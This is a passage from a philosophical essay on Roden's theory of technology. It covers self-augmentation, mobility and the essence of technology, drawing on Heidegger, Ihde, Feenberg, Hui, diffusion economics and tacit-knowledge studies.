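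This is hard to reconcile with the simple pair model. If each technique made the next ones easier to find, a fixed number of researchers should achieve faster and faster growth. The evidence also counts against Ellul, since it suggests that technical progress depends on a large and growing amount of human work that somebody has to pay for. If progress would slow down without a constant supply of new researchers, it is not happening almost without decisive human intervention, unless "decisive" refers only to the contribution of single individuals. Progress would depend less on human work if AI systems came to do much of the research.

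The result is less damaging to Roden, who needs only the claim that techniques help to produce other techniques, often in unexpected places. They can do this even as the remaining problems get harder. A new microscope may help a biologist even if the easiest discoveries in biology have already been made. The result also depends on measuring growth in percentages. Suppose a field yielded 1 tonne of wheat when there were 100 researchers and yields 4 tonnes now that there are 400. A gain of 2 per cent was 20 kilograms then and is 80 kilograms now, so each researcher adds as much wheat as before, although the percentage gain per researcher has fallen by three quarters. Percentages are the right measure for testing Ellul's second law, which is about proportional growth, but they may understate how much new technique the researchers are producing.

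### Growth without a planner

Combination can explain how a large, closely connected technical system came about without anyone designing it. The engineers who improved the computer control of temperature had their own reasons for doing so, and did not need to know that biologists would later use it to copy DNA.

Planning can still have some influence on how technology grows, even in the pair model. If a government halved the probability that a pair yields a new technique, perhaps by cutting research budgets, the singularity would come at step 20 instead of step 10. If it banned one of the original 20 techniques at the start, 171 pairs would remain and the first step would yield 1.71 new techniques instead of 1.9. A ban at step 8 would be much less effective, because by then the technique would have contributed to others that the ban did not cover.

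A planner who wanted a particular set of techniques at the end would have a harder task. The planner would need to know in advance what each pair of techniques would produce, and what those products would produce in turn, but the model gives only a probability that something will appear. This is Roden's point about foresight, and it is a good reason to doubt that anyone could have planned the whole technical system in, say, 1870. Keeping the system's growth within limits, like holding a room at twenty degrees, may require much less foresight.

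The model also makes planning look more hopeless than it is, because it treats the probability of 0.01 as a fact of nature. Vaccari makes a similar complaint about writers who present technological growth as a natural force. In practice, the chance that two techniques will combine depends on decisions about what companies will pay for, what universities teach and what patent law protects. Patent records partly support this, since they show that inventors do not search at random. Youn and colleagues calculated that inventors picking combinations at random would almost never pick the same one twice, whereas about 40 per cent of patents reused an earlier combination.

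## Mobility: techniques that move from one use and place to another

The mobility of a technique is how easily people can move it from one use, place or owner to another. Two techniques can combine only if at least one of them leaves the setting where people first used it. For example, computer control of temperature had to reach the biology laboratory before anyone could use it to copy DNA. Roden's argument depends on mobility, because a technique that never left its makers would probably go on serving their purposes.

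The barcode has spread to new places, uses and users. American supermarkets adopted it to speed up the checkout, and shops in most countries now use it. Anyone with a printer can make a barcode, and hospitals print them on patients' wristbands so that nurses can check who should receive which drug.

Other techniques move in only one way. Surgeons transplant kidneys in many countries, but nobody has found another use for the operation. An engineer who leaves for a rival firm across the street takes a technique to a new owner, but its use and place hardly change. A kidney transplant serves the same end in Brazil as in Boston, so the spread of a technique to new places is no evidence that technology lacks an end. Movement between uses is better evidence, and movement between owners counts if the new owner wants something different.

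### What makes a technique mobile

If a technique exists only in the habits of a workshop, anyone who wants it has to join the workshop or hire somebody from it. The master then has some say over who learns it and what they do with it. A written specification, meaning a description exact enough to work from, removes much of this influence, because a reader can use the technique without asking the master's permission or sharing the master's reasons for using it.

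Standard parts have a similar effect. In early nineteenth-century Britain, many workshops cut screws to their own thread designs, so a replacement bolt often had to come from the firm that built the machine. In 1841, the engineer Joseph Whitworth proposed a common thread, which would let a bolt from Manchester fit a nut from Glasgow. A standard bolt can also be used in either a loom or a gun carriage, and its manufacturer does not need to know which.

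Digital techniques move even more easily, because they can be copied exactly at almost no cost. Copying a program, unlike stealing a loom, leaves the original in place, so its owner may never notice. The new user also does not need to understand the program, since the computer carries out the instructions. Open-weight AI models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, are mobile for the same reasons.

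Specification, standardisation and copying make it easier to move a technique, but makers can sometimes use the same methods to keep it tied to its purpose. For example, a printer company can fit its machines with a chip that rejects other firms' cartridges. So whether a technique moves also depends on who designs the parts and what they allow.

### Why an origin does not fix a use

Roden's philosophical argument that techniques escape their makers rests on iterability, the capacity of a sign to work without its author and in new contexts. Derrida (1971) argued for iterability in *Signature, Event, Context* by imagining two people who invent a cipher that only they know, and then both die. Derrida thinks the message they leave behind is still writing. A code is a way of repeating and recognising marks, and a third person could in principle learn to repeat whatever two people can, so no code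 is secret by its structure.

Derrida also argued that nobody can completely determine a context, so no list of circumstances could settle what a mark may be used to mean. Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, explains this as a kind of grafting. People can always detach a sign from one context and attach it to another, where it means something else, as when a line from a love letter becomes evidence in a divorce.

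In his 2018 article, Roden adds that people can repeat a symbol only if they can also misuse it, and concludes that fixed rules of use cannot define it. He mentions the right to privacy in constitutional law. Its scope depends partly on how courts have used the phrase and partly on what later courts decide. Earlier decisions constrain later ones without settling them.

Applied to techniques, the argument has four steps.

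1. A technique is repeatable, by definition.
2. Whatever is repeatable can be repeated without its inventor and in circumstances the inventor did not foresee.
3. In those circumstances, it may serve an end the inventor did not have.
4. The inventor's end therefore does not fix what the technique is for.

The conclusion is plausible but weak. The second step is about what can happen, and it is as true of chipping a flint axe as of writing software. Because every technique is iterable but mobility comes in degrees, iterability cannot explain why techniques would move more freely now than in 1500, or how much harder their movement makes them to control.

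The step from signs to techniques also overlooks that a technique has to work. A sign remains a sign in a strange new context, even if nobody there understands it as its author did, but a technique that is repeated without getting anything done has failed. If a bread recipe reaches a village that has neither flour nor ovens, the villagers can translate, recite or mock it, but they cannot bake with it. A machine is even harder to transfer, because it needs power, spare parts and somebody who recognises the sound of a failing bearing.

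Roden allows for this. He contrasts Derrida, who treats openness to new contexts as an abstract condition of meaning, with the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who locates it in bodies and the arrangements they form. Roden accepts that the systems that make up human beings can join other systems only "when material conditions allow". This qualification makes the theory more believable, but we can no longer use it to work out how far a particular technique will travel, because that depends on the materials, machines and people at its destination.

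### From games to neural networks

Engineers developed the graphics processor, a type of chip, to draw pictures, above all in video games. A game may redraw the screen sixty times a second. At a resolution of 1,920 by 1,080, or about two million pixels, the computer has to calculate roughly 124 million colours every second. An ordinary processor is good at carrying out a varied series of instructions quickly, while a graphics processor has many simple arithmetic units that apply the same short program to many pixels at once. This works because the colour of one pixel usually doesn't depend on the colour of another.

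The early graphics chips could perform only a fixed set of drawing operations. From about 2001, manufacturers let game developers write short programs to run on the chips, for effects such as rippling water. Some scientists realised that if a chip could be programmed to do arithmetic on millions of colours, it could also do it on millions of other numbers. At first, they had to store their data as if it were an image, tell the chip to draw, and read the answer off the result.

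One problem they tried was training neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by numerical weights, and training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers. Most of the work is multiplication. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs requires a million multiplications for each example, and the computer can calculate each output separately, much as it does with pixels.

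In 2007, the chip company Nvidia released CUDA, a system that let people program its graphics processors in a version of the language C, without having to present their calculations as drawing tasks. Two years later, Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford University reported that a graphics processor could train certain neural networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary dual-core processor. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used two gaming cards to train a network with 60 million parameters on 1.2 million photographs, which took between five and six days. In that year's ImageNet competition, their entry failed to include the right label among its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Other researchers soon adopted the method, and Nvidia later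 added circuits to its chips for the multiplications in neural networks.

Much of this fits Roden's account. People who bought games in 2000 were paying for the development of a chip that later transformed AI research, though they had no such end in mind. But the chip could not have moved to just any use. It suited neural networks because they happen to need the same kind of arithmetic as graphics. Nvidia also helped the chip move by spending money on CUDA to attract users who were not drawing pictures. The company wanted new uses and changed its product to suit them, though it did not foresee everything these users would do.

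Nvidia also tried to prevent people from using its gaming cards to earn cryptocurrency. By early 2021, people were buying so many for this purpose that gamers could not find them. Nvidia brought out a card whose software detected the calculations for Ethereum, a popular cryptocurrency, and roughly halved their speed. Within weeks, the company had accidentally published a test version of the software without the limit, and users later found other ways round it. The restriction had some effect while it lasted, but it did not permanently confine the card to the use Nvidia intended.

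### Are techniques spreading faster?

Economists have studied how technologies move between places by estimating adoption lags, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average lag of 45 years, with shorter lags for newer technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended this work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy, in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

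Records often do not show when a technology arrived, so these economists infer the date from how its use grew afterwards. Use grows quickly in a new market, then more slowly. In a simplified version of the model, the annual growth rate, apart from any general trend, is 1 divided by the number of years since adoption, which gives 10 per cent after ten years and 2 per cent after fifty. If telephone use in some country was growing by 5 per cent a year in 1950, the telephone would have arrived there about twenty years earlier, in 1930, a lag of 54 years after its invention in 1876.

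Fink and colleagues found large differences between technologies.

| Technology | Dated from | Countries | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 25 | 117 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 60 | 39 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 24 | 14 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 35 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 63 | 14 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 21 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 | 6 |
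| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 32 | 2 |

Across the whole sample, the lag is about 1.1 per cent shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, or two thirds shorter over a century. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found a similar change in how quickly countries that use little of a technology catch up with those that use a lot. Catching up has been three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for earlier ones.

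Part of this trend arises because the data end in 2023, so a technology that appeared in 2009 could not have a measured lag of more than 14 years. The average leaves out countries that still lack the technology, because they have no lag to measure. Also, the sample's only technologies from after 1990 are three generations of mobile network, and a country with 3G already had the masts, phone companies and customers for 4G. These show how quickly people can replace a technology with an improved version, but a wholly new one might take longer to spread.

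The long lags also need careful interpretation. Solar cells powered a satellite in 1958, only four years after their invention, but for decades they were too expensive to supply much electricity on the ground. Their 56-year lag reflects their price more than any difficulty in moving them. The lag for electric vehicles is counted from an invention date of 1973, when General Motors showed a prototype. Electric cars were already on the roads in the 1890s, and counting from then would make the lag much longer.

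A technology can also arrive in a country without many people using it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced economies do. For cars, the figure is about 24 per cent. Among technologies invented before 1990, the gap is wider for the newer ones, even though those arrived sooner after their invention. For 4G, developing economies are ahead, at 135 per cent, but this figure is based on how many people live within reach of a signal, not on how many have a phone or what they do with it.

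Fink and colleagues say that technologies spread slowly partly because they depend on skills and infrastructure. A car is of little use without roads, petrol stations and mechanics. Their analysis suggests that how long a technology takes to arrive depends more on the technology than on the country. Differences between technologies alone account for about 58 per cent of the variation in these lags, and differences between countries alone for about 28 per cent. But the country matters a good deal for how much people use a technology once it has arrived. Comin and colleagues found that countries that use one technology heavily tend to use the others heavily as well.

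These studies support the claim that techniques now reach new places sooner, at least when people can buy them as finished equipment. They do not measure movement between uses, which matters more to Roden. Everyone on a mobile network has to follow the same technical standard, and the network spreads easily partly because it works the same way everywhere.

Patents give some evidence about how knowledge moves between fields. An inventor who builds on an earlier patent normally has to cite it, so if patents in one class often cite those in another, knowledge has probably flowed between them. *Innovation Network*, a 2016 article by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Ufuk Akcigit and William Kerr, used 1.8 million American patents to map these flows between technical fields. They drew the map from citations between 1975 and 1994 and used it to predict patenting after 1995. A class tended to produce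 more patents when the fields it drew on had recently produced many.

This supports Roden's claim that progress in one domain helps others. It does not show that techniques are becoming more mobile between fields. If the routes had changed much, a map from one period would have predicted the next badly. The patent combinations that Youn and colleagues studied show no steady broadening either. The successful prediction is also slightly awkward for Roden, because it means knowledge follows established routes that people can chart in advance. But Acemoglu and his co-authors predicted only the number of patents in each class, which is much easier than predicting their content.

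### Knowledge that people cannot write down

A baker can feel when dough needs more kneading but may be unable to explain how. This is tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully state. It limits the mobility of techniques because a specification can include only what its author can put into words.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied this problem in the early 1970s among laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, which produces powerful pulses of infrared light from carbon dioxide at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970, and journals soon published descriptions of it. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins reported that none of the laboratories he studied had built a working laser from published articles alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one. Contact with a go-between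 who had only read or heard about the laser was not enough, and even visits to a successful laboratory did not guarantee success.

Some scientists kept things from their competitors, so not all the missing knowledge was tacit. But others left out details that they didn't realize were important. For example, certain wires in the circuit had to be short. A builder who had copied a layout with short wires could have a working laser without knowing this, and would have no reason to mention it to a visitor.

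Collins's study is strong evidence that publishing a technique is not enough to make it mobile. It is less useful for predicting how long a technique will remain hard to transfer. Companies soon began to sell TEA lasers, and a laboratory that bought one could use it without learning to build it. Manufacturers can often spread the use of a technique in this way without spreading the ability to make the device.

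In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, although people often say this is impossible because the physics is in the textbooks. The weapons designers they interviewed described a kind of judgement that newcomers acquire over years of work alongside experienced colleagues. If design work stopped for long enough, this tacit knowledge would disappear as the designers retired and died, and a later government that wanted the bomb would have to reinvent much of it.

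MacKenzie and Spinardi also pointed out that later programmes had found it hard to copy the first. In 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but Soviet scientists did not test their own version until August 1949. This delay does not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet programme also had to find enough uranium and build reactors to make plutonium, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that a second invention would be easier than the first, if only because everyone would know it was possible. By "uninvention" they meant the loss of an ability that people could later recover with effort.

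The United States has since had a small loss of this kind. In the 1980s, it made a secret material called Fogbank for some of its nuclear warheads, and in the 2000s it needed more. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the makers had kept few records and that almost all the staff with the relevant expertise had retired or left. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that one difficulty was that modern purification removed an impurity in the raw material that had helped the original process work. The original makers had not known that the impurity helped, so they could not have written it down.

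Ellul's first law, that technical progress is irreversible, is therefore too strong. Specialists can lose a technique within a generation if they stop practising it. But the government eventually made Fogbank again because it paid for years of work. A technique that many governments or companies still want is much harder to lose for good.

### Which techniques travel easily

Techniques that depend on personal skill can still spread quickly. A surgeon cannot learn to transplant a kidney from a book, but the average lag for kidney transplants was 14 years, the same as for personal computers, compared with 13 years for heart surgery and 19 for liver transplants. These figures cover only 16 to 24 countries, probably ones with good hospitals, so they may overstate how mobile the operations were. Even so, they suggest that tacit knowledge can spread well if the people who have it can travel and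 are willing to teach.

British governments understood this long before anyone called the knowledge tacit. In the late eighteenth century, they banned skilled textile workers from emigrating and banned the export of textile machines. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, left anyway in 1789. He built spinning machinery in Rhode Island, largely from memory, with the help of local craftsmen. The technique had moved to a new place and a new owner, but it was still used to spin cotton.

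Software is the easiest kind of technique to move, because the copy is complete and most places already have computers to run it. Finished devices also move easily if buyers can afford them and have the electricity, roads or mechanics the devices require. Manufacturing methods that depend on unusual materials, specialised equipment and long experience are much harder to move.

A single technology can combine these extremes. People all over the world can rent a graphics processor by the hour and use it for almost any calculation that suits it, but only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. The companies that run those factories have great influence over where and how many of these chips are made, but much less over what people use them for.

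## Essence: whether modern technology has a nature of its own

If people can move techniques freely from one use to another, the techniques seem unlikely to share a nature that they keep in every use. Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who made the best-known case for such a nature, could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same premise. He thought that people in the modern age come to see everything as ready for any use, and that this way of seeing is the essence of their technology. Whether he and Roden contradict each other depends on what "essence" means, and philosophers have used the word in at least three senses.

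An essence may be no more than a definition. If we define a technique as a repeatable way of getting something done, we know what counts as a technique, but not whether two techniques, such as boiling an egg and filing letters, have anything else in common. Roden can accept an essence of this kind.

Other writers use "essence" to mean a shared value, as Ellul did when he put efficiency at the core of technique. If he was right, a hospital that adopts modern methods also adopts a preference for efficiency, whatever its founders cared about.

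In the strongest sense, an essence is a hidden nature that explains how a thing behaves. Every atom of gold has 79 protons, which explains why gold is heavy and does not rust, though goldsmiths worked with it for thousands of years without knowing this. A philosopher who looks for this kind of essence in technology hopes that one fact will explain why power stations, clinics and holiday resorts have come to resemble one another. Roden denies that modern technology has an essence in either of these last two senses.

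### Heidegger and the Rhine

In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), Heidegger accepts that technology is a means to human ends, but thinks this misses what is distinctive about it. He thinks the essence of technology is a way in which things appear to people. He writes that this essence is "by no means anything technological". It is not a machine, just as what makes every tree a tree is not itself another tree.

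Heidegger's main example is a hydroelectric power station on the Rhine. The river's pressure turns turbines, which drive generators, and a network sends the electricity wherever customers want it. An old wooden bridge had joined the banks for centuries and left the river as it was. With the power station, Heidegger thinks, the river has become a supplier of water pressure and so part of the plant. He imagines someone objecting that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape. He answers that perhaps it is, but only as something for tour groups to inspect when the holiday industry sends them there.

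Heidegger uses *Gestell*, or "enframing", for a way of seeing that Hui (2020), in *For a Planetary Thinking*, sums up as regarding every being as a resource "submitted to calculability". Heidegger calls things seen in this way *Bestand*, usually translated as "standing reserve", meaning stock held until somebody orders it.

The theory is appealing because it connects things that otherwise seem unrelated. A forest becomes a supply of cellulose for paper mills, and so does the forester become part of that supply, even if he walks the same paths as his grandfather. Employers likewise call workers "human resources". Hui's example is food delivery, where a platform measures how quickly each cyclist completes an order. The cyclist risks a traffic accident to avoid a penalty for lateness, and is more distressed by damage to the bicycle than by injury to his body.

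Enframing would also explain why nobody controls technology. People can choose between a dam and a coal mine, but Heidegger thinks they never chose to see rivers and hills as stores of energy, and they make all their choices from within that way of seeing. Roden instead explains the lack of control by the number and unpredictability of techniques.

One difficulty for Heidegger's account is that people treated nature as stock long before modern technology. At Las Médulas in Spain, Roman engineers in the first century tunnelled into hillsides and flooded the tunnels until the slopes collapsed, then washed out the gold. Heidegger could reply that the Romans also saw mountains in other ways, for instance as homes of gods, and that only enframing drives out the alternatives.

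That reply makes the theory easier to test. After a fire at a chemical warehouse near Basel poisoned the Rhine in 1986, the governments along the river agreed on a programme to bring back the salmon, and power companies later built fish passes at some of the dams. They seem to have seen the river as more than a supply of water pressure. A follower of Heidegger might say that they had merely added salmon to the stocks to be managed. But if damming a river and restoring it both count as enframing, it is hard to imagine what would count against the theory, and it no longer explains why people do one rather than the other.

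### One artefact, several uses

Feenberg (2020), in *Philosophy of Technology at the Crossroads*, recalls that after the Second World War many scholars thought determinism could explain modernity as a single phenomenon, and that most have since allowed for more cultural variety. The American philosopher Don Ihde contributed to this change with the idea of multistability. He took it from drawings such as the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that can be seen as pointing either up or down. Both views are stable, and neither is the correct one.

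Ihde thought that artefacts are multistable too. When Australian gold prospectors threw away sardine tins in the highlands of New Guinea in the 1930s, local people wore them in their headdresses. The packaging had become an ornament, and each use made sense where it occurred. Multistability has limits, since nobody could have used a tin as a blanket. But Ihde concluded that an artefact is nothing in particular apart from its uses.

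In *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), he also distinguished four relations that people have with technology. People see through glasses and hardly notice them, but they have to read a thermometer. They deal with a cash machine almost as if it were another person, and central heating works in the background. If people relate to their devices in such different ways, a single account of how things appear to people in a technological age is likely to leave a lot out.

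Heidegger could answer that these are facts about particular devices, while enframing concerns the age in which people use them. This answer protects the theory, but it also makes it unclear how the theory relates to any device.

Another limitation of Ihde's approach is that it explains little about how artefacts came to be as they are. *Is Critical Constructivism Critical Enough?*, a chapter on Feenberg's philosophy, criticises Ihde's school for often considering only one person, one technology and the world that person experiences through it. This leaves out the people with authority over how a technology can be used. Robert Rosenberger, a philosopher in the same school whom the chapter treats as an exception, gives the example of a park bench, which has two stable uses, as a seat and as a bed. Some cities remove the second use by fitting armrests in the middle so that homeless people cannot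 lie down.

### Feenberg's two levels

Feenberg locates the variety in design. His account has two levels. At the first, people remove something from its surroundings and reduce it to its useful properties, as when loggers fell a tree and a sawmill cuts it into planks. At the second, people fit the result into a way of life, as when the planks become a house that has to meet building regulations and look like somewhere a family would want to live. Feenberg thinks Heidegger described the first level well but mistook it for the whole of technology.

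Part of Feenberg's argument comes from Herbert Marcuse, a student of Heidegger's who became a Marxist. Marcuse accepted that engineers can state technical principles without mentioning anyone's interests, but argued that the principles take on a definite social content once people apply them. Feenberg's example is the machinery in nineteenth-century factories, which manufacturers built low enough for children to operate. Laws that kept children out of factories changed the engineers' goal to designing efficient machines for adults, and nobody now regards an adult-sized machine as an inefficient version of a child-sized one.

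This is a good argument against treating efficiency as technology's essence. If society decides what counts as a cost, the goal of efficiency gives engineers very little guidance about what to build. Feenberg also partly concedes Heidegger's point, because he finds the first level in all technology, but he considers this common core too limited to determine how people will live with technology.

The core may matter more than he thinks if it always overrides the second level when the two conflict. Heidegger apparently saw no need to look beyond the core. In a 1949 lecture he said that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. An account of technology that treats farm machinery and death camps as the same in essence leaves out almost everything anyone needs to know about either.

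One of Feenberg's favourite examples of users changing a technology is Minitel, a network of terminals that the French telephone company gave to its customers in the 1980s. The company wanted to save on printed directories and encourage use of the telephone lines. Users soon turned the terminals to anonymous chat, often to find company or sex. Feenberg sees this as the public reinventing the system. *Is Critical Constructivism Critical Enough?* objects that the company adapted to the new uses and then profited steadily from them, as other firms began to sell services over the network and advertise their sex chat lines in the street. The chapter adds that some reinventions are plainly bad, such as the misuse of fentanyl patches in the United States.

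Both sides can be right about Minitel. Its users changed what it was for, which they could not have done if the network had an essence that fixed its purpose. The company's profits show only that users can change how a technology is used without changing who benefits from it.

### Hui's many technologies

The Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui extends the argument from designs to whole cultures. He uses the term "cosmotechnics" for the way a people's technical activity connects their ideas of the cosmos and of how to live. He argues that different cultures have had different cosmotechnics, and that philosophers were wrong to treat the European one as technology itself.

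He discusses an ancient Chinese story about a butcher called Ding, whose knife has lasted nineteen years. An ordinary cook hacks at the bone and needs a new knife every month, but Ding has learned to follow the natural gaps in the ox, so his blade meets no resistance. The prince who watches says that Ding has taught him how to care for life, though a modern reader might take the story as a lesson in efficient cutting.

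In *For a Planetary Thinking*, Hui connects this with the historian Arnold Toynbee's remark that East Asian countries turned Europeans away in the sixteenth century because they brought their religion along with their technology. In the nineteenth century, according to Toynbee, the Europeans offered only the technology, and those countries accepted it as a neutral force they could master with their own thought. Hui considers their view naive because he thinks infrastructure contains assumptions about value and knowledge that people do not immediately see.

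Hui supports Roden less than he first appears to. He denies that technology has one essence in every culture, but he accepts enframing as the essence of *modern* technology, which is also what Roden's claim is about. He thinks enframing is making the world more uniform. Ding's knife is evidence that people have lived with their tools in another way, but it doesn't show whether people who use modern technology still can. If Hui is right that they could, enframing is at most a phase. He calls for new local technologies, or "technodiversity", to make that other way of living possible.

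Some limits on this diversity may not come from culture. Vaccari draws on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who thought that a technical object tends to develop according to norms of its own, as its parts come to work together more closely. For example, the fins on an air-cooled engine at first only carried away heat, but in later engines they also strengthened the cylinder head. Simondon thought people of any culture would face the same physical problems, though they might give the solutions very different meanings. This gives engines something like a nature, but it does not show that technology as a whole, which also includes vaccines and filing systems, has one.

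### From free reuse to no essence

Roden's own argument relies on the reuse of techniques. The version below combines its parts from *In and Out of Control* and his 2018 article.

1. If modern technology has an essence beyond a bare definition, then some value or way of seeing goes with modern techniques wherever people use them, and explains what happens there.
2. People can repeat any technique outside the setting in which it arose (its iterability).
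3. In a new setting, people can use the technique for other ends and give it another meaning.
4. So no value or way of seeing goes with a technique everywhere.
5. The technical system contains nothing else that could impose one on all its techniques.
6. Therefore, modern technology has no essence beyond a bare definition.

The model for this is Derrida's argument about language, from which Roden concludes that there are no "semantic essences".

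Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3, because a technique can be put to a new use and still serve the same value. Graphics processors went from games to neural networks, a large change of use, but gamers and AI researchers both wanted more calculations per second for their money.

Heidegger could go further and use premises 2 and 3 to support his own view. If stock is whatever people can send anywhere and use for anything, then the more freely techniques move, the better they fit his description. Electricity from the Rhine, for example, will run a dentist's drill or a church organ. I think Roden's best answer would be that free reuse is much older and more widespread than enframing. Parents have sung other families' lullabies to their own children for centuries without treating them as stock. Reuse therefore doesn't show whether enframing is true. To settle that, we need evidence of how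 people live with their techniques, which Ihde, Feenberg and Hui try to provide.

Premise 5 is also open to doubt. The words in a newspaper could be used to write anything, but if the editor prints only what sells, the paper will have a definite character. Competition might shape technology in a similar way. Even if a milking machine is efficient on one farm and wasteful on another, both owners may be under the same pressure to cut costs. That pressure could bias the whole system towards efficiency even though no single technique has that bias. We would need historical evidence, not an argument from repeatability, to determine how strong the pressure is and whether it leads to similar results everywhere.

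### Has Roden described an essence himself?

If Roden is right that modern technology is self-augmenting, mobile and counter-final, then these three features belong to modern technology everywhere, distinguish it from earlier technology, and explain why nobody controls it. A critic could object that they sound like an essence in the most ambitious sense. The title of Roden's chapter, "New Substantivism: A Theory of Technology", strengthens the objection, since the old substantivists believed that technology has an essence.

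The best reply is that these are features a historical system happens to have and could lose. In the late nineteenth century, rabbits multiplied and spread across Australia, and anyone who wanted to understand Australian farming had to know about it. But multiplying at that rate is not part of what makes an animal a rabbit. Rabbits had lived in Britain for centuries without overrunning it, and their numbers in Australia collapsed when scientists released a virus in 1950. In the same way, techniques might multiply and spread because of patents, universities, cheap energy and open trade, and might do much less of both if these disappeared.

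Roden makes a similar argument elsewhere in the book. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he responds to critics who argue that posthumans could exist only if all humans shared an essential property that posthumans lacked. He replies that these critics wrongly assume that only essential differences between biological categories are significant. Likewise, modern technology can differ from medieval technology in ways that matter a great deal even if neither has an essence.

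The evidence on growth and mobility also fits the reply. Software moves easily, while the manufacture of warhead materials hardly moves, and different models of combination give very different rates of growth. Features that vary this much look more like results of local conditions than like an essence, such as the 79 protons in every atom of gold. Counter-finality is an even weaker candidate for an essence because it is only the absence of a goal, which bricks and thunderstorms share without having a common nature.

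If self-augmentation depends on patents and universities, however, governments can affect it by changing patent law or closing universities. Roden cannot consistently call the lack of control permanent if he thinks its causes are temporary.

This also brings Roden closer to Heidegger, who did not think of essence as a timeless property either. His word for essence, *Wesen*, can refer to how something goes on over time, and he compares the essence of technology with the way a household or a state runs, develops and decays. He thought enframing had a beginning and hoped that people might find a freer relation to technology. But Heidegger explains the whole age by one way of seeing, whereas Roden points to several conditions that could change separately. Roden's view is easier to check and, on the evidence so far, more likely to be true.

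### Who profits and who decides

Vaccari also objects to everyday language that treats technology as an actor, because it hides the people behind the technology. He lists headlines as examples, including one that 5G wireless technology "will muck up weather predictions".

The 5G case supports him. Weather satellites measure water vapour by detecting faint radiation at about 23.8 gigahertz. In 2019, the Federal Communications Commission, which allots radio frequencies in the United States, auctioned a neighbouring band to phone companies for about two billion dollars, although NASA and the country's weather agency had warned of interference. If forecasts suffer, the responsibility will lie with an identifiable agency that sold the frequencies and identifiable companies that bought them, rather than with "technology".

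Vaccari mainly criticises belief in the Singularity that Kurzweil predicts. He compares Kurzweil's appeal to evolution with older attempts to make markets seem natural, and quotes Michael Rothschild's claim that capitalism "just happened". If technological progress and markets are both forces of nature, there is little point in regulating either. He also notes that Kurzweil turned the idea into a business, founding Singularity University with Peter Diamandis in 2008, and later took a senior engineering post at Google. Vaccari finds it ironic that technology companies now promote themselves with substantivism, which began as a warning about technology.

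Vaccari does not mention Roden, and much of the charge does not apply to Roden's view. The believers' story requires technology to have a direction and aims, and Roden denies that it has either. He also does not promise that the result will be good, and without that promise the story loses most of its value as advertising.

But part of it applies to Roden. Phrases such as "planetary technology" draw attention away from the auction and the bidders, just as the headline does, even when the writer adds that this technology has no aims. Roden's thesis is about the whole system, not any one company's decisions, but an executive who wants to avoid responsibility can use "nobody controls this" at least as well as "this was inevitable".

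Vaccari's own argument needs a distinction between profiting from a process and controlling it. Landlords, for example, profit from a housing shortage that none of them planned and that they could not end if they tried. Feenberg observes that a few large corporations have come to control the internet, which gives them real power over something billions of people use. That power might let them direct the wider technical system or only profit from it, and knowing who made money would do little to show which.

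## Itinerary: whether inventions follow a fixed course

Technology could lack an essence and still have an itinerary, or fixed course. Writers who think it has one mean different things. Some mean a fixed order, in which the same inventions follow one another in every possible history. Others mean a fixed destination, so that people end up with the same techniques by whatever route. Neither implies the other, since inventions could arrive in different orders and still lead to the same techniques, or follow a fixed order but stop at different points. A tendency is weaker than either, because it makes an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it.

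### The hand-mill and the steam-mill

Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) asked why the steam-mill came after the hand-mill. He believed that technology advances along a single path, from the hand-mill to steam, then hydroelectric power, then nuclear power.

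He offered three pieces of evidence. Inventors working separately often make the same discovery at about the same time. Most advances are small, and nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. Scientists can say roughly what technology will be able to do in twenty-five or fifty years. He attributed this pattern to two constraints, the knowledge of an age and its skill in making things. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but a useful engine needs large iron cylinders, and even James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble making a piston fit.

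Prerequisites do constrain the order of inventions, but only by preventing an invention from appearing before those it requires. Suppose that metalworking and weaving each have five inventions, that each invention after the first requires the one before it, and that neither craft needs the other. Ten unconnected inventions could appear in 3,628,800 different orders. The prerequisites rule out more than 99.99 per cent of these, leaving 252, but a society can still finish its metalworking first, or its weaving, or alternate between them.

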